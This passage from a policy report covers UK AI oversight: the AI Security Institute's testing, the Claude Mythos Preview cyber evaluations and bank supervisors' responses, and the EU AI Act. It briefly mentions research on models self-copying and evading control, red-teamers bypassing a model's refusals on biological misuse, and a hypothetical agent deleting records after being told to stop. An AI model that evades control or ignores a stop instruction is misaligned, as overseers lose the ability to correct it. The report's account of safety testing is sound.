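Britain's data protection regulator, like Italy's, works across industries, so the "sector" half of the British system is partly organized by hazard. The regulators' funding is also very unequal. The Financial Conduct Authority can charge fees to the firms it supervises. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law in every industry, depends on a government grant, and told the white paper's consultation that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million a year since 2016. A policy that relies on existing regulators will tend to produce good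 AI oversight where the regulator was already well funded.

### From taskforce to Security Institute

The AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, led the taskforce and still chairs the institute. The institute lists more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its staff come largely from AI companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Britain's sector regulators therefore did not lose their experts, as Australia's regulator lost its insurance experts in a reorganization before HIH collapsed, but they did not gain any either.

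When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they told it to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks. They also added a team that works with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect society, objected to the exclusion of bias.

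The next reorganization came on July 22, 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the prime minister split up the science and technology department, which had written the white paper and housed AISI. AISI and AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government, while online safety went to the culture department. The move should make it easier for AISI to warn the prime minister. It also puts AISI in the same department as a new AI Taskforce, whose job includes promoting AI for economic growth.

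### What AISI tests and how

AISI divides its research mainly by hazard and capability. One group measures how much AI systems can help with cyberattacks, and another covers chemical and biological misuse. Researchers working on autonomy examine whether models can copy themselves, do AI research unaided or evade attempts to control them. Those working on control assume a model may be somewhat misaligned and look for ways to oversee it anyway. Others study whether models behave as their makers intend, how AI could sway people's opinions, and how society could cope as critical sectors come to rely on AI.

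The safeguards team studies a model's protections rather than its abilities, by trying to get it to answer dangerous questions that its developer has trained it to refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. They eventually got past the protections of every system they tested.

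*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, describes three testing methods. Automated benchmarks use hundreds of questions to quickly assess what a model knows. In red-teaming, an expert on a threat works through a scenario in depth with the model. In human uplift studies, researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not, much as in a clinical trial.

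In a hypothetical uplift study, 200 novices try to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, half with an AI model and half with only a search engine. If 30 of the novices with the model succeed and 20 of those without it do, the model has raised the success rate by ten percentage points. A benchmark might show that the model can describe every step of the procedure correctly, but not whether a novice could use that information. Uplift studies are slow, though, and a company may release a new model before researchers finish testing the old one.

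AISI tested 16 models in its first year. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that cooperated, and AISI can see some models before release. Its testing depends on the companies' consent, and it cannot delay a release or order a developer to fix a model.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so AISI can test one after release without permission, but by then the developer cannot recall the copies. AISI needs the company's permission to test a closed model, but the company can still repair or withdraw it.

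### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

For *Under the Radar?* (2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute report on this kind of testing, Elliot Jones, Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew interviewed 16 experts and reviewed recent research. They found that evaluations were useful, but that developers could train a model on the test questions and that red-teaming had no agreed standards. They also found that good laboratory results might not predict how a model behaves with real users. Hardalupas argued that safety depends on who uses a model, for what, and whether the safeguards around it work, and so is not a property of the model itself.

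AISI accepts part of this criticism. Ilott and Leung write that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. Uplift studies also address some of the criticism, since they measure what people achieve with a model. But a study of novices attempting a laboratory task is little help in predicting how a tired nurse would use a model to check a dose.

AISI has also begun to look more closely at how AI is used in practice. In 2024 it started a grant program for outside research on the risks of AI in settings such as health care and energy, with £4 million for the first round. For the trends report it surveyed people in Britain and found that about a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year. This measures how many people were exposed to a possible harm, but not how many were harmed. The 2025 remit removed discrimination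 from AISI's work, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism is strongest on that subject, where AISI now does no testing.

### How a finding can reach a regulator

AISI's findings go most directly to the developer, who can fix the model before anyone uses it. AISI also informs ministers and officials, and it publishes some results but withholds sensitive ones. In describing its own work, the institute mentions the prime minister's office, AI companies, outside researchers and allied governments, but no sector regulator.

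Four regulators plan joint work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the competition, data protection and communications regulators founded in 2020 and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the next year. In 2024 they also used it to open a trial service for companies whose products fall under more than one of them. The forum cannot give its members orders. Its members do not include AISI, which is the hub in hub-and-spoke terms, or the MHRA and the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

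AISI's cyber findings have the best route to companies and regulators. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, already advises companies and regulators on attacks and helps victims recover. In 2026 the UK's financial authorities issued a statement to firms after AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. In October the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the cyber center and AISI were working out how to respond to AI-agent incidents, which could spread faster than the emergencies that governments usually plan for.

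People also carry knowledge between organizations. Oliver Ilott left AISI and now leads the AI Taskforce, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the taskforce on security. These appointments tie AISI to the prime minister's officials rather than to the regulators that inspect hospitals or banks.

Suppose AISI finds that a model sometimes deletes records after its user tells it to stop, and a software company has built that model into a program for hospital administrators. AISI can warn the developer and the Cabinet Office. The MHRA has a role only if the program counts as a medical device, and administrative software usually does not. The data protection regulator can step in if patients' records disappear. The hospital may not know which model its program runs on, so it might not realize that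 a public warning naming the model applies to it.

### Cells that neither side covers

The table places some of these bodies on a grid of sectors and hazards. "Tests" means that a body tests the general-purpose model. "Can act" means that it has power over the organization that uses the model, since none of these bodies has general authority over the model's developer.

| Sector | AI-assisted cyberattack | Discrimination | AI agent that ignores instructions |
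|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | AISI tests; financial regulators can act | Nobody tests centrally; financial, equality and data regulators can act | AISI tests; financial regulators can act |
| Hospitals | AISI tests; the health department can act | Nobody tests centrally; equality and data regulators can act | AISI tests; the MHRA can act if the product is a medical device |
| Retail | AISI tests; the data regulator can act if personal data is at risk | Nobody tests centrally; equality and data regulators can act | AISI tests; no regulator has clear responsibility |

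The law against discrimination is strong and covers every sector, but regulators have to find it one employer or lender at a time, even if the same model is causing it everywhere. An agent in a shop presents the opposite problem, because AISI might find the fault but would have no regulator to pass it to. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) had warned of such gaps, finding patchy oversight or none in recruitment, retail and much of central government's own work, such as running the benefits system.

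Biological weapons do not fit the table well because the danger does not come from a sector's use of AI. AISI tests for the hazard, and the Health and Safety Executive regulates laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. This leaves out anyone working outside a regulated laboratory and the developer whose model is helping them.

Most new money has gone to work organized by hazard. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million in October. It also announced £165 million for biosecurity, including an AI Biosecurity Lab, £60 million for AI in cyber defense, and £70 million for a center that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The four items total £415 million, compared with the £10 million provided in 2024 for regulators' AI skills. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because much of the new money will pay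 for defenses instead of evaluation. But none of the four items gives a sector regulator more people who can interpret AISI's results.

### Where legislation stood in late 2026

Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which would give it more power and independence. Two years later, Parliament had not passed such a law. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on November 18, 2026, stated that AISI "is not a regulator". The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

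The committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards. Two of them make risks harder to find: the lack of legal powers to obtain models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The absence of compulsory incident reporting keeps findings from the people who need them. The government also lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, so it might be unable to act on the findings it does receive. The committee wanted targeted laws and a general duty on developers to prevent harm. Members of the House of Lords had already called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, as *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September.

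Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, similarly argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that laws need expert institutions behind them. He cited the laws Parliament passed in the early nineteenth century to protect children in factories, which achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The factory inspectors, however, had legal powers as well as expertise. In Britain today, most of the state's expertise on frontier models is in AISI, while other bodies hold the legal powers.

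The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the bill closest to joining the two. It would update cybersecurity rules for essential services such as energy, water and hospitals. The rules address one hazard, but ADS Group's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* notes that 12 regulators apply them. The bill would also clarify what information those regulators may share with other public bodies and let them recover their costs from the companies they oversee.

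On October 19, 2026, the government proposed an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment was meant to help establish how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. The government was also considering how organizations should report near misses. Such a system could supply the pooled reports that no British body now collects.

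Smith (2026) read the amendment much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of it. If an energy company used an AI model, she argued, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its model or require the developer to test it, and impose sanctions for refusal. On this reading, Britain would gain power over developers through their customers in regulated sectors. It would still have no power over a developer that supplied no essential service, even if criminals used its models to attack one.

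The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still going through Parliament.

A general requirement for independent testing looked less likely. On December 5 Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She said AISI receives £80 million a year, while annual spending on AI worldwide exceeds £2 trillion. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so this gap alone does not show that AISI is short of money.

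Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing the same weekend, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to American and Chinese models, including those it needs for its defense. The government preferred to seek international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

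Smith cites some evidence on the delays that worry Reynolds. Research from the Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Britain had no law on frontier AI, so its delays must have other causes. The extra four percentage points in the EU roughly indicate the effect a stricter regime might have, but the EU also differs from Britain in other ways, including its many languages and its competition rules. The figures also do not show how long the delays lasted, which matters a good deal to a hospital or bank waiting for a model that could find security flaws in its systems.

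## Claude Mythos Preview and the bank supervisors, 2026

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic held it back from general release and gave roughly 50 organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. The organizations included Amazon, Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

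Over the following months AISI tested the model as a cyber hazard, while bank supervisors in several countries worked out what it meant for their sector. The case therefore shows organization by hazard type and by sector applied to the same model.

### AISI's tests in April and May

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to the model and published its first results on April 13. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to exploit a flaw planted in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. *A Mythos moment?*, by Bank for International Settlements economists Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), gives a slightly lower rate of 68.6%, and puts GPT-5.5,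 which OpenAI released a few weeks later with similar ability, at 71.4%.

Each of these exercises tests one skill, while a real intrusion combines dozens. AISI therefore built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over completely, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, but it got stuck on the site's ordinary computers, so the failure is little evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment.

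The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with network access. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The result was a more direct concern for small firms than for JPMorgan, because large banks spend heavily on security.

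In May the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. The improvement on the company network, from 3 successes to 6, could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split nine successes in twenty attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The industrial result is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had finished that simulation before.

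AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend, but AISI could not tell by how much. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the set every time, so the test was too easy to measure the full extent of its ability.

### The first warnings to banks

In the week of Anthropic's announcement, before AISI's results came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest US banks. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the administration told them to take the model seriously and use it, and that Wall Street banks began testing it internally. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that fears about the systems that carry payments between banks had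 helped draw Bessent's attention to AI.

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), emailed technology, security and risk chiefs at banks and insurers on April 29. The email named Claude Mythos as an example of models that "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation" and recommended a set of practices. The public learned of it only in July, when Reuters obtained a copy with some of the recommendations redacted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*).

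The Bank of England had already planned to test a different kind of AI risk. Its tests were to focus on "herding", in which AI systems make similar trades and so deepen a market fall, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A financial supervisor is well placed to think of this risk, which would be unlikely to occur to a cyber tester. But the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was now also worried that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open."

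Britain already had a forum for such a problem, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together the financial authorities, the National Cyber Security Centre, large banks, insurers and the companies that run market infrastructure. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the group met on April 22 and announced that the industry was "prepared". The claim is hard to check because the group includes the firms whose preparation was in question.

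### The British statement of May 15

Three weeks later the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury were less reassuring. In a joint statement on May 15 they warned that current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber work, and did it faster and more cheaply. The statement, which the Financial Conduct Authority published, asks firms to act in several areas:

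- Boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to set direction, and spending should reflect them, including the exposure from old systems that vendors no longer support.
- Firms should be able to rank and repair flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, using automation where it is appropriate.
- They should know which outside software and services they depend on, including open-source code, and be ready to fix flaws that others find in it.
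- They should limit who and what can reach their systems, and consider automated defenses that work at the speed of an AI-driven attack.
- They should be able to recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

A footnote adds that the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations" and reinforces existing messages, so a bank that had fully followed the existing rules would have had nothing new to do. The statement was still useful because it told boards which of their duties had become urgent and what supervisors were likely to ask about. It sets no deadlines and does not define what counts as fast enough.

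Raconteur reported that the government had also been considering standardized tests for the AI models British banks use, after the Bank of England warned that voluntary monitoring was not frequent or systematic enough. Such tests might have combined AISI's methods with the supervisors' powers. A member of the House of Lords asked about the need for them. The Treasury minister Lord Livermore replied on June 1 that existing rules already required firms to manage AI risks and that AISI tested frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He mentioned no plan to connect AISI's testing with those rules.

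### A risk that the model tests could not show

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, discussed frontier AI on June 26. Banks often run old, interconnected software, and each repair can break something. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), a surge of repairs could cause errors and outages that spread across connected services, even without a criminal attack.

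Suppose a bank installs 100 software repairs a month and one in 200 causes an outage. It has an outage about every two months. If AI tools find six times as many flaws and the bank repairs them all with the same care, it has three outages a month. The bank could test each repair for longer, but then known flaws would stay open for longer. The right balance depends on the system. An hour-long outage in a payment system may do more harm than leaving a minor flaw open for a week.

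AISI's simulations measured only the attacker's side, so they could not have revealed this problem. Finding it took people who knew how banks run their software. This is good evidence that sector regulators have to interpret the results of central testing.

### The Fed's missing access

In June Anthropic added more than 150 organizations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The Federal Reserve, which had helped raise the alarm about Mythos, still did not have access to it. On July 15, 99 days after Anthropic's announcement, the Fed's new chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that he was asking for access to Mythos and other advanced models for the Fed and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. CNBC could not establish whether the Fed later obtained access (*The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI*, 2026).

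Anthropic decided who could use the model, apart from a short-lived federal export-control order on newer versions in June. In April it said it was in discussions with US officials, including those at CAISI, the government's AI testing body, and CISA, the cybersecurity agency. Some banks had the model, but the supervisor of many of them had neither a copy nor any say in who could use it.

| Organization | Could it test the model? | Could it press banks to act? |
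|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes, from before release | Only by publishing advice |
| JPMorgan Chase | Yes, from April | It controlled its own systems |
| Federal Reserve | Not by July 15 | Yes, as a supervisor |
| CAISI | In talks with Anthropic in April | No supervisory power |

The gap mattered most for the Fed's own systems, because the Fed runs services that banks use to pay one another. It mattered less for supervision, because an examiner who hasn't used Mythos can still ask a bank how quickly it repairs serious flaws, and AISI's published results showed roughly what the model could do. But an examiner without access finds it harder to judge whether a bank is using the model well or has missed flaws the model would find.

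Limiting the number of users also made sense, because each new user is another place from which the model could leak. Bailey supported some restriction because of what such models could do in an attack. A supervisor might not need its own copy if a trusted evaluation body ran tests for it, as the hub would in a hub-and-spoke design. It is unclear whether CAISI did anything like this for the Fed.

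### Whether AISI told the supervisors

In Britain, AISI and the supervisors were in direct contact by May at the latest. Bailey (2026) set out the arrangements in a July 9 letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which had asked who was in charge. He wrote that the resilience group had met in May with firms, authorities, the cyber center and AISI to discuss the new models, and that the Bank was also working closely with AISI and could draw on its guidance and expertise.

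AISI could therefore reach the bank supervisors through a group that the financial sector had set up for other emergencies, even though AISI does not belong to the forum where several British regulators coordinate their digital work. It is unclear whether supervisors saw any results before AISI published them. In the week of the American meeting, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the government had "taken action based on our findings", according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. That statement does not make clear who had been told about the findings.

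Much of AISI's traceable influence came from publishing its test results. Bailey's letter refers to AISI's public evaluation of GPT-5.5, and the Bank's July financial stability report also used AISI's testing, according to the trade body UK Finance (2026). Aldasoro and colleagues based their account of the models' abilities largely on the same published tests. Any central bank could read these results without an agreement with Britain or Anthropic.

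CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which developed Mythos, had agreed at Bailey's request to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities that he chairs, on weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's cyber defenses. This information was closer to what supervisors need than AISI's scores were, because it concerned real software. But it came from a company describing its own product, so supervisors also needed a source without a commercial interest.

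### Closer questioning by the autumn

The supervisors paid more attention to AI over the summer, but a sector supervisor has to cover a new hazard from the same budget as its old ones. On July 14, a member of the Treasury Committee asked Bailey about the fall in Bank staff working on climate risk. He replied that the Bank had to allocate its people according to relative risks, and that AI had "come up the league table very rapidly" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

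By October, three leading US regulators, including the Fed, were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI. They asked whether banks used Chinese technology, had AI agents in their cyber defenses, and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks for better recovery plans. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) attributed these details to people familiar with the matter.

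The regulators were now also asking about AI that banks had installed themselves, which AISI had not tested in April. A simulated network attack shows what an outsider with the model might do to a bank, but only someone who can inspect the bank can answer questions about the AI it has installed. In his July letter, Bailey described two recovery measures that the Bank might come to expect for critical services: the ability to rebuild computer systems from scratch in an isolated environment, and a stand-in facility that would keep a minimum service running.

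Two developments suggest that this pressure has limits. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged US regulators to drop recent policies that had raised the threshold for criticizing banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep ahead of AI-enabled risks. In November the British authorities warned again that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. They published further practices for firms, but Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reported that these too were non-binding and were separate from the formal consultation on cyber rules.

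It is hard to know from outside whether the questioning made banks safer. Bailey told Parliament he could describe firms' preparations only in aggregate, because information about individual firms was confidential. Such confidentiality is normal in bank supervision, but it means nobody has published the figures that would best test the supervisors' work, such as how long banks take to repair serious flaws now compared with March.

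### Was AISI indispensable?

Large banks heard about the risk within days of its discovery. Banks with access to Mythos Preview could search their own systems for flaws, and others could at least repair known flaws faster. Supporters of sector-based bodies and supporters of hazard-based bodies can both cite this result in their favor.

One argument for AISI is that it could independently check the first warning, which came from Anthropic. Anthropic had a commercial interest in a reputation for powerful models, so banks and officials had reason to wonder whether it was exaggerating. AISI tested the claim with the same tests it gave other companies' models. The law firm Stephenson Harwood argued that the evaluation confirmed some of Anthropic's claims and countered extreme fears that the model was a push-button weapon. A bank supervisor would have struggled to do this work itself, whereas AISI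 had been building cyber tests since 2023 and had older models' scores to compare with the new one.

But the order of events suggests that AISI was not indispensable. Bessent and Powell summoned the banks before AISI published anything, and Anthropic's announcement alone was enough to start the discussion in London. AISI made the warning more precise and credible. This may have mattered more in May, when supervisors had to decide what to ask of firms and needed to know that a second developer's model could do much the same.

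The stronger argument for a hazard body is that it could warn supervisors when a developer does not. Anthropic publicized the danger of Mythos Preview and gave AISI access. Had a developer missed its model's abilities, or preferred not to discuss them, only an outside tester could have given supervisors the first warning. That tester would need access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI's success with Mythos Preview therefore depended on Anthropic's decision to grant access, and the company decided differently five months later.

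### Could only the supervisors turn the finding into action?

Supporters of sector regulation can point out that AISI's advice to organizations was general and voluntary. Bank supervisors knew whom to call at each bank, could ask again the next month, and had legal powers to use if the answers were poor. Treasury and Fed officials could bring the chief executives of competing banks into one room within days, which would be difficult for a testing institute. The supervisors also understood the danger of hasty repairs.

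However, some of the clearest evidence of action comes from the maker of the Firefox web browser, a company that no bank supervisor oversees. The number of security flaws it fixed each month rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Anthropic said it had used the model to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by May 22. Banks run a lot of shared software, so they benefit when its makers repair it. An AI developer or a cyber agency could report flaws directly to those makers.

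The supervisors' authority does not normally extend to the companies that supply shared software. A bank can repair its own systems and still fail because a cloud company or software supplier has been slow to repair theirs. Under a British scheme, the Treasury can designate suppliers as critical to finance, which brings them under the financial regulators. In April a parliamentary committee criticized the Treasury for not committing to designate major AI and cloud companies before the end of 2026. In July Bailey expected the first designations within days, but he warned that smaller suppliers outside the scheme might also matter because some serve several sectors.

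Supervisors were therefore best placed to make sure that banks acted, but had a much smaller role in repairing the software that banks share with everyone else. Neither they nor AISI could require Anthropic to change the model. Anthropic's own decision to restrict who could use the model probably did the most to limit attacks in the first weeks. The effect of that restriction was bound to fade as other developers caught up, and within a month OpenAI's model was scoring about as well on AISI's tests.

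### Hospitals, water and other sectors

The improved May results may have been more relevant to a water company than to a bank. Mythos Preview had now completed the industrial simulation, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Utilities use such systems to run physical equipment like pumps. This simulation also had nobody defending the network.

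Hospitals and water companies could use the same general advice as everyone else. In its April report, AISI advised organizations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, and referred them to the cyber center for guidance. On April 30 Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, drew on AISI's findings in a single notice for small businesses, large organizations and infrastructure, and government (ASD, 2026). It could advise them all quickly because they faced the same hazard. On June 22 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly called for faster repairs.

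Finance received early support that went beyond general advice. Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos* noted in April that financial regulators were the first to act in Britain. They had a standing group, a close relationship with a small number of large firms, and money for the work. Few other sectors have all three. The Environmental Protection Agency had dropped its cybersecurity requirement for water inspections, so a small American water utility that ignored the warnings was less likely than a bank to face questions from an examiner.

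This is a problem for banks too. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that finance depends on sectors such as energy and telecoms, and that those sectors' preparations matter more to financial stability as attacks get faster. He hoped that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would raise standards in those sectors. The Bank of England's supervisors can ask a bank how it would cope with a power failure, but they cannot inspect the power company.

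## The EU AI Act: models judged by hazard, applications by sector

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides oversight by both sector and hazard. It classifies an application as high-risk based on the product it belongs to or the field people use it in, and leaves most supervision to national authorities. The European Commission's AI Office enforces separate rules for general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

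Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to test a closed model without the developer's consent, which Britain's AISI cannot do. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

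### How the Act sorts applications

An application can be high-risk in two ways. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and radio equipment. AI that is one of these products, or performs a safety function in one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Annex III lists fields of use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan.

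Article 74 of the AI Act sets out who supervises these applications. The authority that already checks a type of product will normally supervise the AI in it, so a medical-device regulator will also enforce the AI rules for medical devices. The national financial supervisor covers AI that a bank uses in direct connection with its financial services. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, cover AI in policing, border control and the courts. Governments can choose the supervisor for most other fields, including hiring and education.

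The condition about financial services mixes the institutional and functional models of financial supervision. The financial supervisor oversees a bank's credit-scoring tool because a bank uses it to lend. The same bank's tool for screening job applicants has no direct connection with a financial service, so whichever authority the country has chosen for employment oversees it.

The requirements hardly vary by sector. Whether an application grades exams or reads X-rays, its maker has to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and security. Legislators aimed these requirements at faults that AI can have in any sector, such as bias and unpredictable behavior. The Act uses sectors to decide which applications need scrutiny and who provides it, but supervisors in different sectors will look for much the same faults.

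### What the code of practice makes a developer evaluate

The strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could affect the EU on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

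The Commission published the details of compliance in a code of practice in July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considered the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the code's text and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. These experts had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter's rules, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

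The code is voluntary. A company can follow it to show that it meets its legal duties, or show this in another way. Following the code creates no formal presumption of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has breached those duties.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that signatories must give particular attention:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon.
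- Loss of control.
- Cyber offence, meaning a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation, such as using a model to deceive large numbers of people into changing their behavior.

Before release, a company has to identify the systemic risks of its model, analyze each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the process. It also runs lighter tests during development and continues to monitor the model after release.

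For cyber offence, a company might write a scenario in which a criminal with little training uses the model to break into a hospital. It could test the model against a simulated hospital network, then add other evidence, such as how well real hospitals defend themselves. The code requires the company to define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards for each tier. If the model reaches a tier for which its safeguards are too weak, the company has to strengthen them. The company also has to estimate when its future models will exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far.

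The company therefore writes the scenarios, sets the tiers and runs most of the tests. It must justify its choices to the AI Office, but the code doesn't set a common score at which a model fails. This makes the AI Office's power to run its own evaluations important, because otherwise it would mostly be checking whether a company had followed its own plan.

The code partly addresses the objection that testing a model reveals little about harm in use. Signatories agree to consider the software that people may build the model into, as far as they can foresee it. A developer can foresee that its model will be used in hospital software, but will rarely know how a particular hospital checks the output.

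Discrimination is not among the four named risks. Developers still have to consider broader risks to fundamental rights, but the EU relies mainly on its application rules to catch biased hiring or lending tools. This is stronger on paper than the British arrangement, because the EU's rules will require the maker of a high-risk tool to check it for bias before selling it.

### The Digital Omnibus: later dates and a stronger AI Office

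The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted an amended version on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes took effect on July 27.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for Annex III fields such as lending and hiring from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in Annex I products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt unless its maker significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

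The exemption gives companies a reason to launch products before the deadline. A bank that starts using a credit tool in November 2027 could keep using it under the old rules for years. Replacing the general-purpose model inside the tool would probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether a routine update by the model's developer would.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more responsibility for applications. The original Article 75 let the Office supervise an application when the same company had made both the application and its underlying model (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*). The amended version makes the Office the only authority that enforces the Act against such a company. The new rule also applies when two companies in the same corporate group made the model and the application,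 and when the AI is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The main benefit is that authorities in 27 countries will not each investigate the same chatbot.

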